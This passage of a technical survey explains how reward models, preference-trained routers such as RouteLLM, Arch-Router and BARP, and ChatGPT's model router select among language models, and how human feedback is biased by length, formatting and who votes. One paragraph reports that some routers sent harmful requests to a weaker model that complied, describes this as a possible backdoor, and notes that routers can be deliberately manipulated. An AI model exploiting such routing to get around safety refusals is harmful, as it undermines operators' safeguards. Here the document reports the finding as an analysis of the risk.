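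This selection averaged 67.4 over four tests, compared with 62.7 for the best single model. Using the best model for each test would have achieved much of that gain, averaging 65.9 without the 32 scoring calls that four judges need for every question. LLM-PeerReview uses no preference data, so its score measures how the models rate each other's answers. That may be adequate for arithmetic, but it is a weak basis for predicting which tone an anxious parent would prefer.

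Other methods keep the reward model and try to make it more reliable across a pool of models. *RoBoN* (2025) distributes the N samples among several models one at a time and adds a bonus for agreement with the answers it has already selected. *CTTS* (2025) combines several reward models, which it chooses by how often they rank a correct answer above an incorrect one on questions with known answers.

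### How often reward models are right

RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model gives its highest score to the one good answer among four, so random guessing scores 25%. *RMGAP* (2026) explains that this is stricter than a test on pairs because ranking a single bad answer above the good one is enough to fail. A reward model that is right on 90% of pairs would pass about 73% of the time if its errors were independent (0.9³). The benchmark's 1,865 prompts cover six areas, one of which is scored differently because its prompts have several correct answers.

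The best reward model in Malik and colleagues' 2025 results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on telling relevant answers from off-topic ones and 96.7% on safety, but only 77.6% on mathematics and 66.3% on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". Most other models did far worse on such instructions, so an operator shouldn't expect a preference score to enforce a rule about what an answer may contain.

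In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), the judge writes criteria for each task and uses tools to check them. It scored 55.0% on the same instruction-following questions, compared with 41.9% for the next best model in the paper. Skywork scored higher the year before, though the details of the two tests may have differed.

Benchmark scores help predict best-of-N performance. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers to questions from seven other tests. The results had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark scores. However, all 16 answers came from the same model, so the experiment didn't test selection among answers from different models. The correlation also seems weaker for individual tastes. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of only 0.26 between its own ranking of reward models and their best-of-N results, and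 0.09 for the two alternatives it tested.

Reward models agree with people less often than these benchmark scores might suggest. Li and colleagues compared two reward models with human votes on Arena, using 120 to 376 pairs of answers in each area. They left out ties, so guessing would match the votes about 50% of the time.

| Questions | Arena's own reward model | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
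| Coding | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Other specialist subjects | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday requests | 74.2% | 59.6% |

The Skywork model had scored 78.4% on RewardBench 2, where guessing gets only 25%. Part of the difference is that RewardBench 2 mostly rewards correct answers, while people sometimes vote for incorrect ones. People also disagree with one another, which keeps any reward model well below 100% at predicting their votes. Arena's model had the advantage of training on votes, probably much like those in the test. Some of the researchers work for Arena.

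The choice of reward model can also change which language model looks best. When Li and colleagues used each reward model to rank 18 language models on everyday requests, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.25. In the other three areas, they added results from tests with known answers, and the correlations were higher, between 0.84 and 0.99, partly because both rankings included those same results.

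The health service could check a reward model against a set-aside portion of its own votes on answers from its own pool. With 400 votes and 70% agreement, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points, which is small enough to tell the two reward models in the table apart on everyday requests.

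## Choosing a model from human preferences

A reward model scores answers that already exist, while a router has to predict which model's answer people would prefer before any model has written one. If the strong model usually explains when to wake a feverish child but omits it this time, a reward model can give that answer a low score, but a router can't take the omission into account because it has already chosen the model. A router's training records also don't need to include the answers, only the request and which model's answer people preferred.

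### RouteLLM: from votes to a routing decision

In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) trained routers on records of this kind to choose between a strong, expensive model and a weak, cheap one. In the main experiments, these were a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B, an open model. Both are long out of date, so the figures below are historical, but the method is still a clear example of how to turn votes into routing decisions.

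The votes came from Arena's voting site, then called Chatbot Arena. Visitors typed a request, saw answers from two anonymous models, and picked a winner or declared a tie. Ong and colleagues started with 80,000 comparisons and trained on about 65,000 of them, which covered 64 models. Those models form 2,016 possible pairs, with about 32 votes per pair on average, far too few to learn which requests GPT-4 wins against Mixtral.

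They therefore sorted the models into ten tiers by leaderboard score. They classed models in the top two tiers as strong and those in the third as weak, so a vote for any strong model over any weak one counted as a win for the strong group. This provides much more data, but it treats the models in a tier as interchangeable, even if one is good at code and another at poetry.

The router learns from these records to predict the probability that the strong model wins on a given request. The operator then sets a threshold α between 0 and 1, and the strong model answers if the predicted probability is at least α. If α is 0.6, the router sends a question about a child's fever (predicted probability 0.72) to the strong model and a request to reword a birthday message (0.45) to the weak one.

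The probability of winning doesn't measure how much better the strong model's answer would be. If the strong model has a 70% chance of winning on a limerick and the same chance on a question about mixing two medicines, the router treats them alike. An operator who cares more about the medical question has to account for that separately, for example by lowering the threshold for sending medical questions to the strong model.

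Ong and colleagues tried four ways of making the prediction. Similarity-weighted ranking needs no training. For each new request, it fits Bradley–Terry scores for the strong and the weak side, and a vote on a very similar request counts about ten times as much as one on an unrelated request. Matrix factorization, a technique from film recommendation systems, represents every model and every request as a list of numbers. It combines a model's list with a request's list to score the model on that request, and the gap between two models' scores gives the probability. The other two routers use language models, BERT (a small model from 2018) and Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to read the request and output the probability directly.

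They also added two sets of machine-labelled data. In the first, GPT-4 judged about 120,000 comparisons between its own answers and Mixtral's, at a total cost of around $700. The second contained about 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and they used the known answers to decide which model had won.

GPT-4's judgments outnumber the human votes by almost two to one, so the routers trained with them learned mostly from GPT-4's preferences. Ong and colleagues object that Zooter, the router that learned from a reward model, can inherit that model's biases. The same objection applies to their own routers trained with GPT-4's judgments, although they took recommended steps to reduce bias in those judgments.

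### What the threshold costs

Suppose the strong model costs $10 per thousand requests and the weak one $1. If a share *s* of requests goes to the strong model, a thousand requests cost

10*s* + 1 × (1 − *s*) = 1 + 9*s* dollars

Sending 30% to the strong model costs $3.70, which is 63% less than using it for everything.

A router that sends a random 30% of requests to the strong model also costs $3.70. Suppose the strong model would give a better answer to 400 of the thousand requests and an equally good one to the rest. A random 300 would include about 120 of those 400. If a trained router's 300 included 240 of them, people would get twice as many better answers for the same money.

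Ong and colleagues measure this as the share of the performance gap that a router recovers:

(router's score − weak model's score) / (strong model's score − weak model's score)

In the example, the random router recovers 30% of the gap and the trained one 60%.

The threshold sets the cost only indirectly, because the cost also depends on how many requests reach it. If 30% of last month's requests had a predicted probability of at least 0.6, then a threshold of 0.6 should cost about $3.70 per thousand requests. If a flu outbreak raises that share to 45%, the same threshold costs $5.05. An operator with a fixed budget therefore has to keep adjusting the threshold.

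The table shows the percentage of requests that the best router in each case had to send to GPT-4 to recover 50% or 80% of the gap. MT Bench contains open-ended questions, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

| Test | Best router (50% / 80% of gap) | Random router (50% / 80%) | Reported saving (50% / 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT Bench | 13.4 / 31.3 | 49.0 / 78.1 | 3.66× / 2.49× |
| MMLU | 35.4 / 70.3 | 50.1 / 79.9 | 1.41× / 1.14× |
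| GSM8K | 33.6 / 63.3 | 50.0 / 80.1 | 1.49× / 1.27× |

The reported savings compare the trained router with the random one. Compared with sending every request to GPT-4, the savings are larger, but quality drops. Ong and colleagues put the price of GPT-4 at $24.70 per million tokens and Mixtral's at $0.24. Sending 13.4% of MT Bench to GPT-4 and the rest to Mixtral would cost about $3.50 per million tokens, a seventh of GPT-4's price.

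They describe the result at that setting as 95% of GPT-4's quality, because the router scored 8.8 and GPT-4 scored 9.3. But 8.8 is halfway between the two models' scores, so Mixtral alone must have scored about 8.3, or 89% of GPT-4's quality, at 1% of the price. When the weak model is nearly as good as the strong one, almost any router will reach a high percentage of the strong model's score.

Human votes alone did not produce a useful router for every kind of question. Routers trained only on Arena votes did about as well as random routing on MMLU and slightly worse on GSM8K. On MT Bench, the BERT router had to send 78% of requests to GPT-4 to recover half the performance gap, much worse than the random router. Adding the 1,500 exam questions, less than 2% of the training data, cut the share of GPT-4 calls needed on MMLU from 45.0% to 35.4%. Ong and colleagues think the votes helped so little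 on MMLU because people on Arena rarely ask exam questions. For the health service, this suggests adding a small set of its own medical questions with known answers instead of relying on votes from a general chat site.

The biggest savings came after training on a language model's judgments and were measured on MT Bench, which a language model also grades. They are therefore weaker evidence about human preferences than the use of Arena votes suggests.

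The routers also worked, without retraining, with models that were not in their training data. The best ones recovered 80% of the performance gap between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet by sending 36.4% of requests to Opus, while a random router had to send 72.3%. For two sizes of Llama 3.1, the figures were 29.4% for the best routers and 76.3% for a random one. Ong and colleagues conclude that the routers had learned general features of requests that separate strong models from weak ones. However, these features may be something other than how difficult a request is.

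### Topic instead of difficulty

*How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) tested whether routers recognize easy requests. Its benchmark, DSC (for "diverse, simple, and categorized"), includes one-step sums, beginners' programming exercises and plain translation requests, which a weak model should handle as well as a strong one. A router that judged difficulty would send most of these to the weak model.

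They tested three RouteLLM routers and two commercial ones from Amazon Bedrock, a service for renting models. One Bedrock router chooses between two Llama models and the other between two Claude models. The table gives the percentage of requests sent to the strong model.

| Router | Simple code | Easy LeetCode | Simple sums | Translation | Writing | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
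| RouteLLM, matrix factorization | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 4 |
| RouteLLM, BERT | 100 | 100 | 98 | 93.8 | 45 | 8 |
| RouteLLM, Llama 3 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 97.9 | 55 | 48 |
| Bedrock, Llama models | 32 | 24 | 70 | 65.3 | 75 | 69.3 |
| Bedrock, Claude models | 30 | 7 | 64 | 79.5 | 70 | 10 |

The RouteLLM routers sent nearly every sum and programming exercise to the strong model, however easy, so they seem to have learned that strong models win on mathematics and code. That is a reasonable first guess from the votes, but it wastes $9 on every thousand one-step sums if the strong model costs $10 per thousand and the weak model costs $1. The commercial routers did much better on code but still sent most of the sums to the strong model.

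Some of the decisions may have been right, since a small model from 2024 probably did not match GPT-4o on all 540 easy problems from LeetCode, a site for programming practice. The percentages also depend on the threshold, which Kassem and colleagues left at its default. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 cut the share of MT Bench mathematics questions that went to the strong model from 100% to 0%, but also sent more role-play requests to the weak model. An operator who adjusts the threshold to correct the routing of one topic therefore also changes the routing of others.

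The results on harmful requests are more worrying. Two of the RouteLLM routers sent over 90% of them to the weak model, Mistral-7B in this test. Mistral-7B complied with all of the harmful requests, while GPT-4o refused all of them when they weren't disguised. Anthropic's fallback also sends dangerous requests to a weaker model, but it relies on that model being unable to help much or having its own safeguards. Training a router on preferences ensures neither, and the weak model may simply have less safety training than the strong one.

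Kassem and colleagues don't settle why this happens. They link the pattern to similar requests in the training data, which they call a possible backdoor, but they also report that training examples of this kind mostly favoured the strong model. One plausible cause is that people tend to vote for a model that fulfils a request over one that refuses it. The health service could have the same problem. People who ask for a dose may vote for the fast model because it often gives one, and a router trained on their votes would then send dose questions to the model most likely to break policy D. The operator's rule prevents this by removing the fast model from the list for those questions, regardless of the votes.

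People can also deliberately manipulate routers into sending a request to a model that the operator didn't intend for it.

### Arch-Router: the operator writes the preferences down

Operators who know which model they want for each kind of request don't have to infer this from votes. In *Arch-Router* (Tran, Paracha and colleagues, 2025), the operator writes a table of request types, each with a short description and a model. A type can be a broad domain, such as finance, or a specific action within it, such as summarizing a financial report. If no action fits, the router can fall back on the domain. Tran and colleagues call each entry a "route policy", although it doesn't limit what the chosen model may write.

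The health service's table might look like this:

| Request type | Description | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Questions about taking, storing or combining medicines | Cautious |
| Symptoms | Questions about what a symptom means or when to seek care | Strong |
| General information | How the body works, healthy eating, exercise | Fast |

Arch-Router, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, reads the conversation and the descriptions of all the request types, then outputs the name of the type that fits best. A separate table lists the model to use for that type. The operator can replace the strong model with a newer one by changing one cell in the table, without retraining anything. The operator can also see why a request went to a particular model, which is much harder with matrix factorization.

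The parent's message asks how much paracetamol to give and whether to wake her son, so it fits both the first and second rows. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping descriptions lead to arbitrary choices. The operator could add a row for questions that fit both, or state that "Medicines" takes precedence, much as policy D settles conflicts between its rules.

In tests on four public sets of conversations and requests, Arch-Router scored 93.17% on a combined measure of how often it matched requests to the right type, compared with 92.79% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 89.74% for GPT-4o. It was also over 28 times faster than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though it ran on its developers' own server while the commercial models ran through an outside service. Tran and colleagues work for Katanemo Labs, which makes the router, and all the models they compared it with are now old.

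The 93.17% score measures only how often the router followed the table. The score would have been the same if the operator had assigned the worst model in the pool to every row. The preferences in the table are the operator's, though Tran and colleagues describe this as routing aligned with human preferences. Nobody in these tests compared the answers the chosen models would have written.

### BARP: learning only from the chosen model

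Once a service is running, its operator usually sees only one answer per request. If the strong model answers the fever question, the operator may find out how good that answer was, but not how good the cautious model's answer would have been. Statisticians call this bandit feedback, after a gambler who learns only about the slot machine he has just played.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, trained a router called BARP under this restriction. For each request, BARP picks a model and receives a reward based only on that model's result:

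reward = *w* × quality − (1 − *w*) × cost

Quality and cost are both scored from 0 to 1, and any cost above a chosen cap counts as 1. The weight *w* is how much the operator or user cares about quality relative to cost, and BARP receives it as an input along with the request. During training, Wei and colleagues drew a new random *w* for each example, so a single router learned to handle every trade-off. They also had BARP choose models partly at random, because it might otherwise have settled on one model early and missed a better one.

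In the earlier health service example, the fast, cautious and strong models have predicted qualities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. If the cap is 10 units, their costs are 0.1, 0.4 and 1. When *w* is 0.8, the rewards are 0.46, 0.48 and 0.52, so the strong model is the best choice. When *w* is 0.5, the rewards are 0.25, 0.15 and −0.05, so the fast model is best. The operator can change *w* from one request to the next without retraining the router.

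BARP averaged 70.8% over eight benchmarks. Always using the largest model, a version of GPT-4, averaged 68.5%, and GraphRouter, which was trained on every model's results on every question, averaged 60.6%. BARP's answers cost about a seventh as much as GPT-4's. Its advantage over GPT-4 came almost entirely from two sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. On the other six benchmarks, the two were within 1.3 points of each other.

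Wei and colleagues simulated the feedback by taking stored benchmark results for all the models and hiding every result except the chosen model's. The quality score came from correct answers or, for open-ended tasks, from GPT-4's ratings. The operator of a live service would need another source for this score, and a user's thumbs-up is much less reliable than a benchmark's answer key.

### RouteJudge: votes that count for or against routers

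RouteJudge, described by Lai and colleagues, uses users' votes to evaluate routers rather than train them. The two models that routers recommend most each write an answer, and the user compares the answers without seeing the models' names, costs or response times. Each router that recommended the winner earns one point, with half a point for a tie and nothing for "both bad".

Suppose nine routers recommend the strong model for the fever question, six recommend the cautious one and four recommend the fast one. The user sees answers from the strong and cautious models and prefers the cautious one. The six routers that recommended the cautious model get a win, the nine that recommended the strong model get a loss, and the other four get no result. A router that often picks a good model few others recommend will therefore rarely get credit for it. Lai and colleagues publish each router's participation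 rate partly for this reason.

By June 8, 2026, the platform had collected only 109 votes on 19 routers. RouteLLM's matrix-factorization router had the highest Elo rating, a score computed from wins and losses as in chess, while another router had the highest win rate, at 80%. RouteLLM's similarity-weighted router won only 27% of the time. Even a router in all 109 comparisons would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and most took part in fewer. The ranking, which Lai and colleagues call an initial snapshot, could therefore easily change.

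### Four meanings of "preference"

These systems are all described as taking preferences into account, but they would respond quite differently if the health service's users began to prefer shorter answers.

| System | Whose preference | Recorded as | If users come to prefer shorter answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM | Arena's voters, plus GPT-4 as judge | Which model won on a request | Routing changes after retraining on new votes |
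| Arch-Router | The operator | A table of request types and models | Nothing changes until the operator edits the table |
| BARP | The operator or user | A weight on quality relative to cost | Nothing changes unless the quality score rewards brevity |
| RouteJudge | The platform's users | Votes credited to routers | The ranking of routers changes, but their choices stay the same |

RouteLLM comes closest to choosing the model that people would like best, but it uses votes from strangers on a general chat site. Arch-Router gives the operator the most control, and suits decisions that the operator wouldn't want votes to change. In BARP, the "preference" is only how much someone is willing to pay for quality, and the definition of quality comes from elsewhere. An operator could combine these methods, using a table for sensitive requests, votes for the rest, a cost weight for the budget, and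 blind comparisons to check the results.

RouteJudge's voters don't know how long each answer took or what it cost, so speed and cost don't affect how they compare the texts. But in ordinary use people care about waiting, as OpenAI found with ChatGPT.

### ChatGPT's router

According to OpenAI, the GPT-5 router chooses a model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, whether the request needs tools, and explicit instructions such as "think hard about this". Its three training signals (users switching models, preference rates and measured correctness) can conflict.

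Suppose a man asks a tax question, waits two minutes for the reasoning model to answer correctly, and then switches to the fast model for the rest of the conversation. Measured correctness counts in favour of the reasoning model, but the switch counts against it. What the router learns depends on how much weight each signal gets, which OpenAI doesn't specify in its description.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 (9to5Mac, 2025), and the reaction was hostile. CEO Sam Altman blamed the automatic switcher for making GPT-5 perform significantly worse at times, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to GPT-5 backlash, outlines next steps* (2025). He promised better routing decisions and a clearer indication of which model was active.

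Better routing decisions would have answered only part of the criticism. Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that many users were upset at losing older models that had served them as therapists or friends. A router that always chose the most accurate model could still disappoint someone who wanted GPT-4o's manner. Combining models was also an older idea than OpenAI's publicity suggested. William Falcon, head of the AI company Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that it dated from around 2018.

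The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* describes how OpenAI soon added a menu that let users keep the router or choose a mode themselves, and also brought back GPT-4o. Altman expected most users to want Auto.

Shortly after launch, Altman said the router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. By these figures, the router chose reasoning models more often than people had chosen them for themselves, but the figures don't measure whether people liked the results. The change was also expensive. If the figures for free users were shares of requests, and reasoning cost $10 per thousand requests and a fast answer $1, the average cost per thousand requests would have risen by about half, from at most $1.09 to $1.63.

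OpenAI announced in release notes of December 11, 2025 that it was withdrawing the router from the free and $5 Go plans. Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025) reports that OpenAI's stated aim was to give users more control. The Decoder summarizes a WIRED report that gives other reasons. A source familiar with the matter told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of daily active users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. OpenAI said that, according to user feedback, people on these plans preferred the standard chat experience. The Decoder adds that the cost of reasoning models was likely a factor too.

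"More control" is the least convincing of these reasons, because OpenAI had already added manual modes in August and could have kept Auto as one of them. The claim about daily users rests on one unnamed source, but it fits OpenAI's account of the feedback. If the claim is right, the router failed to meet a preference for speed that comparing finished answers would have missed. People might have voted for the reasoning model's answer in a side-by-side comparison and still have left because they had to wait for it. The Decoder argues that OpenAI should have taught users that slower answers are often better. That might help with a tax question, but many people ask ChatGPT things for which a quick answer is good enough.

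Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router. OpenAI had planned to merge the fast and reasoning abilities into a single model "in the near future", but it continued to offer separate ones. It retired GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5 Thinking from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, as Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) had reported it would. When GPT-5.4 was current, Plus subscribers chose among Instant, Thinking and Pro, but ChatGPT could still switch models depending on a request's complexity unless they turned this off in the settings, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT n’utilise pas une seule IA*. After the release of GPT-5.5, automatic selection was on by default for paying users, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT facilite enfin le choix du bon modèle*.

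OpenAI changed the controls again in August 2026. Techlusive's *ChatGPT Free users to get unlimited text chats* (2026) reports that free and Go users now get GPT-5.6 Luna, a light and fast model, with a Think button for harder questions. Plus and Pro subscribers get the larger GPT-5.6 Sol and a slider that sets how much it reasons. It is unclear how much automatic switching remains for these subscribers.

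On the free plan, people again have to recognize for themselves when a question needs more thought. Fewer than 1% of free users used reasoning models before the router arrived. A button next to the text box is easier to find than a model in a menu, but if people press it as rarely as they once chose those models, nearly all their hard questions will get Luna's quick answer. The loss in quality may be smaller than in 2025. Financial Express' *ChatGPT Update* cites internal OpenAI tests in which Luna made 62% fewer factual errors than the previous default model.

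## Biases in the feedback people give

If the health service's users vote for long answers over correct ones, a router trained on their votes will learn to pick the wordiest model, and collecting more votes of the same kind won't correct this.

### Bias, noise and disagreement

Feedback is biased when the recorded preferences differ systematically from what people would want on reflection, or from what is correct. Collecting more data in the same way reduces random error but not bias. If people vote on two equally good answers, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 votes and about 1 point with 10,000.

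Suppose 55% of people would choose the shorter of two answers after thinking it over, but the longer one looks more thorough, so only 45% vote for the shorter one. Increasing the number of votes from a hundred to ten thousand would turn an inconclusive result into a clear lead for the longer answer, which most people would not choose on reflection.

Careless clicks make the gap between two answers look smaller than it is. If 10% of voters hit the wrong button at random, a true preference of 73% shows up as 68%, and the gap in Bradley–Terry scores shrinks from 1 to 0.77. More votes won't restore the gap, but the better answer still comes first.

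Disagreement isn't an error at all. When half of the parents want detail and half want brevity, an even vote is accurate.

### Length, formatting and confidence

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) measured how much presentation affects votes on Arena, which LMSYS then ran. It added the difference in style between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(*a* beats *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_a − s_b + γ × *z*)))

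Here *z* is the difference in style and γ is how strongly voters respond to it. For length, *z* starts as (length of *a* − length of *b*) / (length of *a* + length of *b*), so a 20-token difference counts much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Fitting γ along with the models' scores removes the estimated effect of style from each score.

Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, followed by the number of lists, at 0.031. If the unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, a model whose answers are one standard deviation longer would win 56% of comparisons against an otherwise equal model. The table shows what happened to four models' places on the August 2024 leaderboard.

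| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The formatting control moved some models further than the length control did, although its coefficients are smaller. This is probably partly because long answers contain more lists. When LMSYS controlled for formatting but not length, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, so the measured effect of formatting also included some of the effect of length.

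These figures come from observing votes, not from an experiment, and LMSYS warns that length and quality may be correlated. An answer to the fever question may be longer because it explains when to wake the child. Style control would then underrate the model that wrote it.

A year later, the data company Scale AI found a similar pattern in its own chat application, which periodically asks users to compare two answers. According to the company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th place to 10th. Controlling for formatting moved OpenAI's o3 from 9th to 5th, because o3 often returned plain text where other models used headings and bold type. An operator can fix this formatting difference in the display software without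 changing the model.

Voters in Scale AI's comparisons also tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that they took the wait as a sign of deeper thought, but it doesn't rule out other causes. Controlling for loading time moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from 2nd to 7th. That correction is fair only if voters were responding to the delay itself rather than to a better answer that the extra time produced. People who have agreed to compare two answers are probably more patient than the ChatGPT users who reportedly left when the router made them wait.

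LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* has since extended Arena's controls to include the number of emoji and how positive or negative an answer sounds. None of these controls measures confidence, so a confident-sounding answer keeps whatever advantage its tone gives it. The health service could measure this effect by writing the same advice with and without phrases such as "this is probably" and showing the two versions in random order. Because the advice is identical, any difference in votes must come from the wording. People also tend to reward answers that agree with their existing beliefs, and controlling for length or layout will not remove that bias.

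### Answers that voters can't check

Suppose one answer tells the parent to wake her son every two hours and another tells her to let him sleep. She asked because she doesn't know what to do, so she will probably vote for the explanation that seems clearer.

A minority of informed voters may not be enough to correct a bias toward answers that read better. Suppose 30% of voters recognize that an answer is wrong and reject it, while the other 70% choose it three times out of four because it reads better. The wrong answer still wins, with 52.5% of the vote. If uninformed voters keep choosing it at that rate, it wins whenever fewer than a third of voters recognize that it is wrong.

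In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji compared how crowd workers, experts and language models judged answers that contained deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Factual errors are harder to notice, because a reader has to know the fact or look it up.

The same judge can also reach different verdicts with and without scoring criteria from experts. In *Meta-Router*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with scoring criteria that 262 physicians helped write. They collected answers from a strong model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a much smaller one, Gemma 3 12B. GPT-5-mini scored each answer against the physicians' criteria. It also compared the two answers without the criteria, giving 1 if Gemini's was better, 0 if they were about equal and −1 if it was worse.

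After the two sets of labels were rescaled to have the same spread, the scores based on the criteria favoured Gemini by about 0.47 less, on average, than the plain verdicts did. Without the criteria, then, the judge seems to have overrated the strong model. Some of the 0.47 may be an artefact of the rescaling, because a difference in points and a verdict of better or worse aren't naturally on the same scale. One language model also produced both sets of labels, so the result doesn't compare a crowd with doctors.

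### Who gives feedback

Most people never click thumbs up or thumbs down, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Suppose the strong and cautious models each serve 1,000 users and satisfy 90% of them, and 5% of satisfied users click thumbs up. Each model then gets 45 thumbs up. Of the strong model's 100 dissatisfied users, 20% click thumbs down. Of the cautious model's, 40% do, because many of them wanted a dose and are annoyed that they didn't get one. The strong model's approval is therefore 69% (45 of 65 clicks) and the cautious model's is 53% (45 of 85), even though both satisfied the same number of users.

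Scale AI publishes unusual detail about its voters. About 89% have a college degree, 57% have an advanced or professional qualification, and the median age is 31. Only 7.4% are 55 or older, so the voters could be a poor guide to what the health service's older patients would prefer. A few enthusiasts don't dominate the results, because Scale AI allows one account per verified person and users with fewer than 20 comparisons account for 95.3% of the total. Scale AI doesn't compare users who vote with those who skip.

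An operator can give more weight to votes from groups that vote too rarely. If people over 55 are 30% of the health service's users but cast 10% of its votes, each of their votes would count three times. This works only if the older people who vote have much the same preferences as those who don't.

Who gets asked also affects which questions appear in the data. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of the sessions in which people chat with a single model into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the questions collected this way are longer and harder, with more coding and more detailed instructions. Arena also found two new biases in these votes. People favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena now corrects for both by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry formula, as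 it does for style.

If a feedback system discards comparisons when users skip the vote, every comparison it counts has a winner. This can make differences look larger. Suppose 40 of 100 people skip because they see no difference, and the others split 36 to 24. The winner gets 60% of the votes, but it would get 56% if the 40 skips counted as ties, with half a vote for each side.

### What pooling hides

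The health service's users also differ in what they want. A ranking of models based on one person's votes can differ considerably from the pooled leaderboard, though part of the difference is noise because most people cast few votes.

Pooling does the most damage when one group has much more at stake than another. Suppose 70% of users slightly prefer a short answer about painkillers that leaves out a warning. The other 30% take blood thinners, and following the short answer could cause them serious bleeding. If everyone votes for what suits them, the short answer wins by 70 to 30, and its Bradley–Terry score is higher by

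ln(0.7 / 0.3) = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85

The gap would be the same if the 30% found the short answer only a little curt, or if everyone had identical tastes and 30% of the votes were careless. Suppose the short answer is worth 1 to each person in the majority and −10 to each person in the minority. Its average value is then 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, but a system trained on these votes would favour it because the votes don't record how much anyone gains or loses.

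A result from social choice theory (the study of how to combine individual rankings into a group decision) shows when Bradley–Terry scores fitted to pooled votes rank three or more answers by their total wins. They do so if voters compare every pair of answers equally often and the voters for each pair come from the same population. When each person votes according to a fixed ranking, the resulting order matches the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule that gives each option one point for every option a voter ranks below it. The scores give this order because they reproduce each answer's total wins, as in the earlier fever example, and with equal numbers of comparisons, a higher score always means a higher predicted total.

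Under the Borda count, an answer can come first even when a majority prefers another. Suppose 60 of 100 users rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. If everyone compares every pair, A gets 120 wins, B gets 140 and C gets 40. B comes first, although 60% of users prefer A to both of the others. B may be a good compromise, since nobody ranks it last and 40 people rank A last.

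But the compromise depends on including C in the comparisons. Without C, A beats B by 60 to 40 and comes first. An operator who adds or retires a weak model can therefore reverse the order of two other models even if nobody's preferences change. If some pairs are compared much more often than others, as is normal in a live service, the order can also depend on how the operator chose the pairs.

### Models that never get a second chance

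The feedback problems described so far affect any system that learns from votes. Routers have an additional problem because they get no feedback on the models they don't choose.

Suppose the health service also gets legal questions, such as whether an employer can demand a doctor's note. The strong model satisfies 70% of the people who ask, and the cautious model satisfies 60%. The router tries each model three times, then always picks the one with the higher approval rate. The strong model has a 22% chance of getting at most one thumbs up in its three tries, for a recorded approval rate of 33% or lower. Unless the cautious model also does badly, the router sends every legal question to the cautious model from then on. After 10,000 more questions, the router has a precise estimate of the cautious model's approval rate but still has only three votes on the strong model.

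An approval rate that starts too high soon corrects itself. If the cautious model starts with three thumbs up out of three, the router keeps choosing it, and its rate soon falls towards 60%. But the router may never correct a rate that starts too low. If the strong model's developer later improves it on legal questions, its rate won't reflect that either.

RouteJudge has a similar gap for models that few routers recommend. When models are tied on recommendations, Lai and colleagues choose the one with fewer past comparisons, which helps a little.

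The usual remedy is exploration, which means sometimes choosing a model that doesn't currently look best. If the router picks at random for 5% of 10,000 legal questions, each of the two models gets about 250 random picks. If everyone leaves feedback, the strong model's estimated rate from those picks is 70%, with a margin of error of about 6 points, which is enough to show that the 33% estimate was wrong.

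Exploration gives some users a worse model. Even after the router knows that the strong model is better, it sends 250 people in every 10,000 to the cautious model at random, which leaves about 25 more of them dissatisfied. Staying with the wrong model would have dissatisfied about 1,000 more people, so exploration is worthwhile here. But if the alternative satisfied only 20% of people, exploration would add 125 dissatisfied users, none of whom agreed to take part in a test. An operator should at least limit exploration to the permitted models, so that a dose question never goes to the fast model just to collect data.

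A router can explore more efficiently by concentrating on models with little data. One common method judges each model by the top of its margin of error. After one success in three attempts, the strong model's true success rate could plausibly be as high as 79%. After 600 successes in 1,000 attempts, the cautious model's could be as high as about 63%. The router therefore tries the strong model again, and stops only if enough further failures bring its upper limit below the cautious model's.

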